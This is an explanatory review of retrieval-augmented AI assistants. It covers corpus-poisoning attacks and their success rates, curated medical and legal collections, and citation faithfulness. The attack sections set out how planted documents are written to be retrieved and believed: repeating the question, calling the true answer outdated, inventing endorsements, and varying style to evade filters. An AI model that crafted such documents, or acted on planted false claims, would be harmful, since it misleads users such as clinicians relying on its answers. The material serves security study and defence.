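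Ordinary false paragraphs did much better. On one set of questions, about half of them reached the top five results without any wording aimed at the retriever, and the attack succeeded for 69% of questions. On another set, nearly all of them reached the top five, and the attack succeeded for every question. A false statement about the right subject may therefore need no special technique, because it already resembles the question.

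### Five false texts among millions

PoisonedRAG was the first systematic test of attacks designed to meet both conditions. The attacker knows the question in advance and can add five texts for it, but can't read the corpus or use the system's language model. In the harder version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. Part of each text resembles the question, and the rest supports a false answer. GPT-4 wrote this second part, usually within two or three attempts.

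Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three public benchmarks. Natural Questions (a corpus of 2.7 million passages) contains real Google queries, HotpotQA (5.2 million) has questions that need facts from more than one document, and MS-MARCO (8.8 million) draws on web pages found through Bing. Before the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. Afterwards, it gave the attacker's answer to 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and which of eight language models it used.

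A planted text competes only with the passages that would otherwise be in the top k, so the attack can work with just five texts, about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus. Adding a million pages about football wouldn't make it harder for the false leaflet to reach a pharmacist. The same attack succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The number of passages the system retrieved matters more. It passed five to the model, and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions 96% of the passages the model read were false. The model rarely had a correct passage to compare with the false ones, so the test doesn't show how well it would choose between them. When the model received 50 passages, only about a tenth were false, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

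The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that wrote its own search queries and could search several times, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three benchmarks. Many newer assistants work this way. Two designs that check whether passages are relevant before using them still gave the attacker's answer for 73% to 87% of questions. The false passages were relevant, so these checks were unlikely to reject them.

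The attack hardly affected other questions. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 of them, and the planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. An administrator who tested the assistant with a standard list of questions would probably miss the attack unless the list included the attacker's question.

### From five texts to one

Planting five texts for every question isn't always practical, since an outsider may have only one chance to submit a leaflet or edit a page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also point out that five false texts can outnumber the genuine evidence. Most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they checked had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text, its success rate fell to between 52% and 83%.

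The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text that dismisses the correct answer as out of date. The attacker doesn't know which retriever or language model the system uses but knows the correct answer, perhaps from asking the system beforehand. In tests with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the attack succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions on the same three benchmarks.

The product formula shows where the improvement came from. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the retriever returned PoisonedRAG's single text for 99% of questions and the attack succeeded for 52%. For the simpler version of CorruptRAG, the figures were 98% and 89%. Dividing success by retrieval gives

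PoisonedRAG: 0.52 / 0.99 ≈ 0.53

CorruptRAG: 0.89 / 0.98 ≈ 0.91

Retrieval was almost the same, so the gain came from how often the model accepted the false answer once it had read it.

This would be hard to fix by training models to ignore claims that other documents are out of date, because such claims are often true. When the regulator cut the tolvarine limit from 40 mg to 30 mg, its notice would have said that the old limit no longer applied. The assistant should follow that notice and reject a false leaflet that makes the same kind of claim, but it may not be able to tell them apart by wording alone. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detector designed to find injected instructions caught 95% of them but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

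*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, another attack that needs only one document, designed for complicated questions. The document covers every part of the question, then adds a recent date and an invented endorsement from a suitable institution. The attacker knows the question but not the retriever or the model. On the original corpora of three benchmarks, the average success rate across six models was 87.0% for HotpotQA, 81.5% for MS-MARCO and 77.8% for Natural Questions. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

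AuthChain's documents were slightly less likely than PoisonedRAG's to reach the top five retrieved results, but its attacks succeeded more often, by about 22 to 37 percentage points on average. As with CorruptRAG, the improvement came after retrieval.

The success rates in *One Shot Dominance* may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any response that contained the false answer as a success, even if it mentioned that answer only to reject it. Zou and colleagues used the same method and checked some of their results by hand, which lowered GPT-4's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%. The error could be larger for attacks that lead the model to discuss two competing answers.

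*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested planted documents that present a false answer as an update to the old one. Each document gives the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it and attributes the new answer to several authorities. The attacker again knows the question but not which retriever or model the system uses. The attack succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions against four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

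The main ToxicRAG tests used small corpora. The Natural Questions index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. The HotpotQA index had 200 genuine passages, and the MS-MARCO index had 9,139.

The attack succeeded least often on MS-MARCO, at 61% to 63%. Planted documents reached the top five results for only 66% of the questions there, so the model gave the false answer about 92% to 95% of the time when one was retrieved. These rates are approximate because the 66% includes documents planted for other questions. Still, they suggest that the attack did worse on the largest index mainly because the retriever missed the planted documents, rather than because the models disregarded them.

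Lu and colleagues report that ToxicRAG matched or beat the best earlier attack with every model and benchmark, leading by 5 to 9 points on Natural Questions. However, the same attack with the same model and retriever scored 88% in the main test and 71% in a later one, and that 17-point difference is larger than the lead. The researchers ran each test once, didn't guarantee that every attack faced the same questions, and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The results are good evidence that one planted document can be enough to change an answer, but weak evidence that ToxicRAG's way of writing it is the best.

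### Several documents that seem independent

An attacker who can plant several documents may want them to look unrelated. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote five passages for each question, using different styles and giving different reasons for the same false answer. One passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. In their setup, the attacker knows the question and its correct answer.

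The experiments used the full HotpotQA and Natural Questions corpora and three open-weight models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the false answer and left out the correct one. When the system had no defences and the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever, the attack succeeded for 90% to 92% of HotpotQA questions, about the same rate as PoisonedRAG.

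Varying the planted passages made attacks much more successful when the system had a filter that removed groups of similar passages. Average success for PoisonedRAG against two such filters was about 2%, compared with 29% and 26% for the varied passages. People who check an answer by counting the sources that agree face a similar problem. If a supplier's leaflet, a support ticket and a wiki page all put the tolvarine limit at 80 mg, a pharmacist might take this as confirmation, though one person could have written all three.

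| Attack | False texts per question | Genuine passages in the index | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Eight, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | Same three benchmarks | Four from OpenAI, up to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| AuthChain | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 78–87%, averaged across models |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | Four with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% |
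| Divide and Doubt | 5 | 5.2 million (HotpotQA) | Llama, Qwen and Mistral | 90–92% (HotpotQA) |

These rates aren't comparable across attacks, because the researchers used different models, corpora and ways of counting success. For example, AuthChain succeeded for 53% to 83% of questions when Lu and colleagues ran it in their own set-up.

### How the corpus and the retriever change the result

An attack that works on one organisation's documents may fail on another's. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 156,777 technical documents from a network security vendor. The attack planted two documents, one mostly harmless and one with dangerous advice, such as how to get around a firewall. Planted documents tuned for other collections failed in all three scenarios. When Thornton tuned them with the embedding model used to index the vendor's documents, they ranked first or second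 every time.

This suggests that an outsider who knows nothing about the system may have much more trouble than the benchmark results imply. But the test covered only three scenarios, and an attack that works half the time would fail in all three about one time in eight. The test of the unadapted documents also combined an unfamiliar corpus with a different embedding model, so it can't show which of these stopped them. It measured only retrieval, and no model answered any questions.

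Thornton's larger test used 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. With embedding search alone, both planted documents reached the top five results in 38% of 50 attacks. When the system added BM25 keyword scores, the rate fell to zero, whether BM25 had 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight. The attacker had tuned the wording to the embedding model and hadn't tried to match the question's exact words.

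Thornton then tuned the documents for both kinds of search. In a smaller sample of 2,000 posts, both documents reached the top results in all 25 attempts. The paper reports a success rate of 20% to 44% for this attack, where success also required the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless questions. That figure makes hybrid search look more protective than it was. By the same measure, the original attack on embedding search succeeded only 6% of the time.

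Thornton recommends giving BM25 at least half the weight. That weighting stopped the attack that ignored keywords, but the attack tuned for both retrieval methods worked best when BM25 had the most weight.

The definition of success matters even more for Thornton's test on Wikipedia articles. The retriever returned both planted documents in all 25 attacks, but Thornton recorded no successes because it also returned them for almost every harmless question. An attacker trying to show a pharmacist a false tolvarine dose might not care whether the document also appeared for other questions, at least until someone noticed it.

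In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) found that BM25, a keyword search method, was the most exposed of three retrievers, which seems to contradict Thornton. The planted passages in their study opened with a sentence containing the question, so they matched its words almost perfectly. Thornton's original attack matched the meaning but not the words. Whether keyword search helps therefore depends on how the attacker wrote the document.

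Repeating the question in a planted document is also the simpler method, and hybrid search does little to stop it. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it in November 2026 with 623 queries on two small scientific and medical corpora. With hybrid search, a single planted document that included the question reached the top ten for every query on one corpus and for 89% on the other. With five planted documents per query, a small modern embedding model returned at least one of them for 99% to 100% of queries.

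Sung and colleagues didn't generate answers, so their results don't show whether the false passages that reached the top ten would have changed them. On the scientific corpus, genuine evidence remained in the top ten for 55% of the attacked queries, down from 66% before the attack. In those cases, a model would have received both true and false passages.

### Adding a second source

A hospital might hope that a licensed drug reference would outweigh a false leaflet in its own files. Pereira and colleagues tested this idea most closely, in an experiment with 432 combinations of retriever, model, benchmark and other settings. Some systems had only one database, which was poisoned, while others also had a second that was either clean or poisoned.

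On average, adding a clean database to a poisoned one lowered the attack success rate by 4.4 percentage points. Poisoning the second database as well raised the rate by 6.2 points, leaving it 1.8 points higher than with one poisoned database alone.

The clean database was a copy of the same benchmark data, so it added no new evidence. A real drug reference would contain independently written text and could have a larger effect, but it might not help if its entry ranked below the top k. If the hospital and the reference's publisher both relied on the same supplier's leaflet, the reference could repeat the hospital's error.

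Retrieving more passages has mixed effects. Pereira and colleagues found that planted passages were about 9 points more likely to appear when the system retrieved five passages instead of two. But Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the system retrieved many more passages. Retrieving more gives a low-ranking false document a better chance of reaching the model, but it also brings in more genuine passages that compete with the false one. If the false document already ranks first, retrieving more only adds competing passages.

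That second effect did little to stop CorruptRAG, which succeeded about as often with 30 passages as with 5. A claim that the other documents are out of date can apply to any number of them. When Zhang and colleagues added more correct evidence, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only to about 80%.

### How realistic the tests are

In all the attacks that aim for a particular false answer, the attacker knows the question. A supplier can't predict exactly how a pharmacist will ask about tolvarine, but may not need to. PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 79% to 93% of questions after Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase them.

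Sung and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only a few words of the query. They used 162 long queries and planted documents with two randomly chosen words from each query, about a fifth of its important words. At least one planted document reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5%. The rates could be lower elsewhere, because each attack used five documents on a corpus of only 5,183, but words like "tolvarine", "maximum", "dose" and "kidney" are easy to guess.

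Malicious text may not be retrieved if the attacker hasn't tuned it to match users' questions. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues found that untuned text never appeared in the results for natural queries on 11 standard corpora, but tuned text did.

Small corpora are a serious problem for the ToxicRAG results and a lesser one for the Thornton and Sung tests, but PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and Divide and Doubt all worked on corpora of millions of passages. Size may not be the most important difference between these test corpora and a workplace index. An organisation's index can contain a dozen versions of the same policy, and these would compete with a planted version more directly than millions of unrelated Wikipedia articles would.

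The main tests of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG also differed from many working systems in having no reranker, so the retriever's top five passages went straight to the model. Pereira and colleagues didn't test reranking either. Sung and colleagues tried a simple method that favours varied results, but it didn't reduce the share of queries with a planted document in the top ten. A reranker that judges relevance might even move a planted document up, since the attacker wrote it to answer the question, but these studies don't settle whether that happens.

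In some ways, a workplace may be easier to attack than a benchmark. *One Shot Dominance* describes two obstacles for a single false document. Models tend to give answers that several passages share, and answers that match what they learned in training. A hospital's tolvarine limit may appear in one formulary entry and nowhere in the training data, so the false leaflet would compete only with that entry. None of the experiments tested private facts like this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

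The benchmarks also don't measure whether a reader would believe the model's answer. GPT-4 picked many of the false answers at random, and an expert might reject some of them immediately. A pharmacist who knows that the usual limit is 30 mg would probably question 80 mg but might accept 35 mg.

Finally, these success rates apply only after the attacker has planted the document. The overall risk to an organisation also depends on how likely someone is to try to get a document into the index and succeed. The researchers ran their attacks on their own test systems, so their results don't measure how often attackers do this.

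### What is known about newer models

GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest closed models in these experiments, and the researchers did not test the leading models of late 2026. Thornton gave each of five models 15 scenarios, with the planted documents already among the passages the model had to answer from. The results therefore estimate only the second part of the formula, the chance that a model follows a document it has read.

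| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Responses judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Llama 4 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Llama 4 did much worse than GPT-5.3, but 15 scenarios are too few to rank the others. Claude's results also differ between the two columns. Thornton counted a success when the planted material appeared in the response, while another model judged whether the response was unsafe. Claude may have mentioned the dangerous advice without recommending it.

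It is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary false facts. Thornton's documents contained advice such as how to bypass a login system, and developers train models to be careful with that kind of request. A wrong dose in a leaflet doesn't look dangerous, so a model that refused to explain how to disable a firewall might still repeat the dose.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at resisting planted documents. CorruptRAG attacks succeeded 84% to 89% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 92% to 98% against GPT-4o mini. But in the experiment by Pereira and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer about 17 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Scout and was less likely to decline to answer. In Thornton's study, however, a Llama 4 model was the least resistant.

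A stronger model might detect that the leaflet and the formulary disagree, and search again or report both limits, which would be better than choosing one without comment. But if both passages look official and neither comes with a record of who wrote or approved it, even a very capable model may have no good way to tell which limit the hospital uses.

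## Whether curated collections give more reliable answers

A curated corpus is a collection of documents that an identified body, such as a hospital committee or a legal publisher, selects and maintains. Its main attraction is that someone has already decided which documents to trust. Experiments in medicine suggest that curation reduces errors, but AI tools for lawyers have made many mistakes while searching some of the best-maintained collections.

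### Four ways to get an answer wrong

Even when nobody has planted false documents, an assistant can fail in four main ways, sometimes in more than one at once.

| Failure | Example with the tolvarine question | What curation can do |
|---|---|---|
| The needed document is missing | The collection says nothing about tolvarine and kidney function | Fills the gap if the editors cover the subject, but can create one if they don't |
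| The retriever finds the wrong document | The assistant answers from another drug's entry | Removes some irrelevant pages |
| The document is out of date | The entry gives last year's limit | Helps if the editors update it promptly |
| The model misreads the document | The model applies a limit for one group of patients to everyone | Very little |

Curation mainly addresses missing and outdated documents. Its effect on the final answer is therefore limited:

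P(correct) = c × u × r × m

Here c is the chance that the collection contains the needed document, u the chance that the document is current, r the chance that the retriever finds it, and m the chance that the model then reads it correctly. With invented values of 0.95, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.90, the assistant would be right about 71% of the time. A complete, fully current collection would raise this only to 76.5%, because the retriever and the model would still make the same mistakes. The formula ignores correct answers the model gives from memory.

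### The same model with different sources

The best way to measure the effect of a corpus is to change it and keep the model the same. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) did this with three models from Perplexity, an AI search company. The models answered 130 neurology questions, first with access to the whole web and then with access to only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

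| Model | Correct with the open web | Correct with two neurology sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model gained the most. For the two stronger models, the restriction mostly turned slightly inaccurate answers into correct ones and hardly changed the share that were plainly wrong. The restricted models still read live pages, so the gain came from choosing the sites and didn't require a stored collection.

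The test favoured the restricted search because the researchers had based the questions on the Academy's guidelines, which are on those two sites. A hospital that wants staff to follow its own formulary is in a similar position. The gain would probably be smaller when nobody knows in advance which site has the answer.

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared chatbots that used a curated site, Google results or no documents. They put 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The curated source was the public information site of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review. One researcher classified the answers and took unclear cases to an experienced physician. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information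 or unsupported claims that could harm a patient.

| Model and source | Questions answered | Answers with a hallucination | Answers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Cancer Center | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-4, Google | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| GPT-4, no documents | 62 | 23 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5, Cancer Center | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 62 | 25 | 37 |

The curated site clearly led to fewer hallucinations, but much of the difference came from questions that the chatbots using it declined to answer. Half the questions were about subjects the site didn't cover, and those chatbots answered none of them. The Google chatbots answered many, and 17 of their 22 hallucinations were in this half. On subjects the site did cover, 5 of the Google chatbots' 42 answers contained a hallucination, compared with 2 of 52 from the chatbots using the curated site, a difference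 small enough that it could be due to chance.

Whether the refusals are worth it depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. With GPT-3.5, using Google instead of the curated site produced 8 more answers without a hallucination and 12 more with one. If a bad answer does w times as much harm as a good one does good, Google is the better choice only when

8 > 12w, or w < 0.67

For someone deciding on cancer treatment, a bad answer probably does more harm than that. For someone looking for a restaurant, it might not.

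Other studies compare curated documents with no documents, so they are better evidence for retrieval than for curation. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, access to German neurovascular guidelines raised GPT-4o mini's share of correct answers from 20.0% to 57.6%. The remaining errors most often occurred because the retriever hadn't found the relevant passage, although the guidelines were in the collection.

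*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports that adding a German surgical guideline cut hallucinations from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge. Accuracy improved mainly for the weaker models. But retrieval doesn't always help. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison on antibiotics for preventing heart infections, where retrieval made no real difference to one model's accuracy and made two others less accurate.

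### Specialist medical search and general assistants

OpenEvidence is a search tool for health professionals that draws its answers from biomedical literature. It scored 82% on Masanneck and colleagues' neurology questions, about the same as the two stronger Perplexity models did using the open web.

OpenEvidence did better in a comparison with newer general models that could search the web. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and showed 149 physicians pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without naming the systems. The share of comparisons OpenEvidence won exceeded the share it lost by 25 percentage points on accuracy and 39 points on the quality of sources.

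These results don't show how much the literature collection contributed, because OpenEvidence also differs from the other systems in its model and instructions. In the main analysis, the physicians rated source quality without seeing the citations, though OpenEvidence also came out ahead among those who did see them. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

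Feng and colleagues also describe a study in which general assistants beat specialist tools, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. That study used 12 graders from one institution and took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT account. Each kind of product therefore did better on questions from its own users. People may bring different questions to different tools, so an organisation choosing between them would learn more from testing both on questions its own staff have asked.

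### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated US legal research. By early 2024 both sold AI tools that answered from their collections, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't choose them based on the results.

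Eighty questions covered general legal research, and 70 concerned law that varied by place or had changed over time. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it included false information or cited a source that didn't support its claims, so an answer that linked to a real case could still be a hallucination. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that didn't cite sources for their main claims.

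| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, which answered from memory, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. However, the answers that the two Thomson Reuters tools did give weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

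Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete answers largely because it could search only practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not the general body of cases and statutes. The other two tools had access to the documents needed for every question, so their errors had other causes.

To find what caused the hallucinations, Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Westlaw more often found useful documents but misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Hallucinations involving these errors appeared in about 20% of all Westlaw answers, compared with about 5% of all Lexis answers. In several cases, Westlaw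 reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

Up-to-date documents didn't always prevent outdated answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in the title.

A legal database must also keep overruled cases, because lawyers still need to read them. Westlaw's editors mark these cases with a red flag, but its AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then left out citations to flagged cases. If so, the editors had correctly flagged the outdated law, but readers didn't see the flag because the citation was missing.

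Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the main Westlaw tool. It told LawNext (2024) that research into cases and statutes was "not its intended use" and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for that work. The company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. When it later gave them access, they found that the tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

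Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis also said its internal research had found a lower hallucination rate, Lerner reports in Law360 Pulse.

The companies' figures could be consistent with the study, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't claim to have measured the error rate in everyday use, where customers may mostly ask easier ones. But the study is strong evidence against the claim that answering from a trusted collection eliminates hallucinations, since even a few dozen errors are enough to disprove it.

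### Whether newer legal tools do better

The 2024 results apply to products that have since changed. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three newer legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with a version of ChatGPT that could search the web. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the relevance and validity of their citations.

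This suggests that by 2025 a legal database improved the sources more than the answers. But the products used different models, so a weaker model with better documents could have scored the same as a stronger one with worse documents. The products didn't include Lexis or Westlaw, and Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, which could have removed poor performers. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

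Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer Lexis and Westlaw tools for comparing the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw AI 58%, where answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw found most of the relevant laws but also included 596 that didn't fit, while Lexis missed about 70% of the relevant laws. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question may have hurt its score, because the researchers had to cut most of the background information.

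STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. Like the commercial tools, it searched state laws, but it supplied each provision with the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it. This suggests that much of the commercial tools' poor performance came from how they processed the law rather than from which laws their publishers had collected.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two retrievers with four models while keeping the documents fixed. They asked questions about a national civil code and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. On the civil code, 8% to 46% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system.

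The best retriever depended on the model. On the GDPR, switching from keyword search to embedding search raised GPT-5's rate of bad answers from 20% to 36% but lowered GPT-4's from 31% to 20%. The exact rates are uncertain because, for some systems, a narrower measure that counts only contradicted claims found more bad answers than the broader one, which shouldn't happen if both use the same judgments. Still, the range is wide enough to show that using a trusted collection doesn't guarantee reliable answers.

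*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) tested six small models on questions about Bangladeshi law. Giving them the right law, so that they didn't have to retrieve it, raised the accuracy of five models by about 15 to 19 percentage points, but the sixth did no better. Models can also fail because they don't search. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, four models had a tool for searching the law currently in force but never used it.

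These were mostly small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But lawyers still have to check answers from commercial tools. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

### Gaps and missing answers

A closed collection contains only what its editors thought to include. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling the states' unemployment insurance laws. Afane and colleagues used this compilation as their answer key and found omissions. For example, it left out five states with laws or programmes that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. An assistant that searched only the compilation would not have found those five states.

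Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so the 92% isn't comparable with those tools' scores.

A collection from one publisher can also leave out legitimate disagreement. Masanneck and colleagues work in Germany but restricted their models to an American medical society's sites, which made sense for questions based on American guidelines. A German hospital that used the same restriction would miss European guidance, even where that guidance recommended a different treatment.

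If a collection doesn't contain the answer, the assistant should say so, but a basic retriever returns its closest matches however poor they are. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case by another judge and attributed it to Wilgarten. Westlaw AI told Afane and colleagues that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections of the law. A lawyer might be more likely to believe such an answer because it comes from a respected database.

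Nishisako and colleagues' chatbots show that a model can refuse to answer when the prompt tells it to admit that it doesn't know. But GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the Cancer Center's site did cover, so a refusal didn't prove that the information was missing. In Vals AI's test, ChatGPT sometimes said that it couldn't find a law or judgment and then answered from memory. Such an answer can be useful if the reader notices the warning, but part of it has no source.

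### When each kind of source is safer

In one of their questions, Nishisako and colleagues asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer. The question assumes that some mushroom works, and its wording is likely to closely match web pages that promote mushrooms as a treatment. Both Google chatbots named the turkey tail mushroom, and the researchers classed this answer as a hallucination because the claim lacked evidence. They didn't check which pages had led to the answer.

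The curated site is safer here because its medical reviewers would probably not approve a page recommending a mushroom as a cancer treatment. Without such a page to retrieve, the chatbot is less likely to recommend a mushroom. A refusal may disappoint the person asking, but it is much less dangerous than encouraging them to replace treatment with mushrooms.

The live web is safer when the answer has just changed. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI by asking whether the law could stop someone under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court region that includes Texas. The tool answered yes. The researchers counted this as a hallucination because the article it cited explained that the Fifth Circuit had ruled the federal ban unconstitutional.

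On June 21, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, which made "yes" the right answer. Until the editors updated the article, a tool that read it perfectly would have answered incorrectly. The Supreme Court publishes its decisions online the day it issues them, so a live search could have found the new ruling that afternoon. It could also have found a year of older pages reporting that the ban was unconstitutional, so the assistant would still have needed to recognise which decision was current.

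Vals AI's results fit this example. ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal tools only in the category of questions that required the most recent information. A legal publisher may need only hours or days to catch up with a major ruling. But a hospital committee that reviews each formulary entry once a year would take six months on average to notice a new dose limit, unless someone told it sooner.

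## Whether citations show where an answer came from

A citation can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not support the statement, or it may support the statement even though the model didn't use it to produce the answer.

In the tolvarine example, the assistant might link to a formulary page that doesn't exist, or link to the real entry but give a dose that isn't in it. The pharmacist can detect the first error by clicking the link and the second by reading the entry. The assistant might also produce the dose from its training and cite the entry because the two happen to agree. The pharmacist can't detect this, because the link works and the entry confirms the dose.

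Citation support means that the cited document backs the statement, while citation faithfulness means that the model used that document to produce the statement. Support is much easier to measure because a checker needs only the answer and the document.

### Counting supported citations

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that have enough support from their citations.

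precision = supporting citations / all citations

recall = supported statements / all statements

Suppose the assistant gives the pharmacist four statements with five citations:

| Statement | Documents cited | Documents that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's limit is 20 mg a day for adults with poor kidney function | Formulary, supplier's leaflet | Formulary |
| The pharmacy committee reviewed the limit in November | Formulary | Formulary |
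| Tolvarine can cause dizziness | Formulary, drug reference | Both |
| Tolvarine is safe to take with ibuprofen | None | None |

Four of the five citations support their statements, so precision is 80%. Three of the four statements have support, so recall is 75%. The ibuprofen claim could be the most dangerous part of the answer, but it doesn't lower precision because it has no citation. If the assistant kept only the citation for the November review, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 25%.

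Neither measure weights statements by importance. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", and none on "three months". All five could be accurate, making precision 100%, but the reader already knew the title and still has no source for the length of the coma.

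Researchers often automate the check with a model that tests whether one text implies another. Testing each cited document separately fails when a statement depends on two sources together. For example, neither the formulary nor the regulator's page alone supports "the hospital's limit is stricter than the regulator's", but together they can. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by joining all the passages cited for a statement before checking it.

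### Answering first and citing afterwards

In post-rationalisation, a model produces an answer from memory and then searches for a document to cite. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might cite a document that states this, and the citation would be correct even though the answer came from memory. It might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears there.

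Some systems add citations in a separate step after the model has written its answer, so those citations can't show which sources the model used. Other systems have the model write citations along with the answer. These can reflect the sources the model used, but they aren't guaranteed to.

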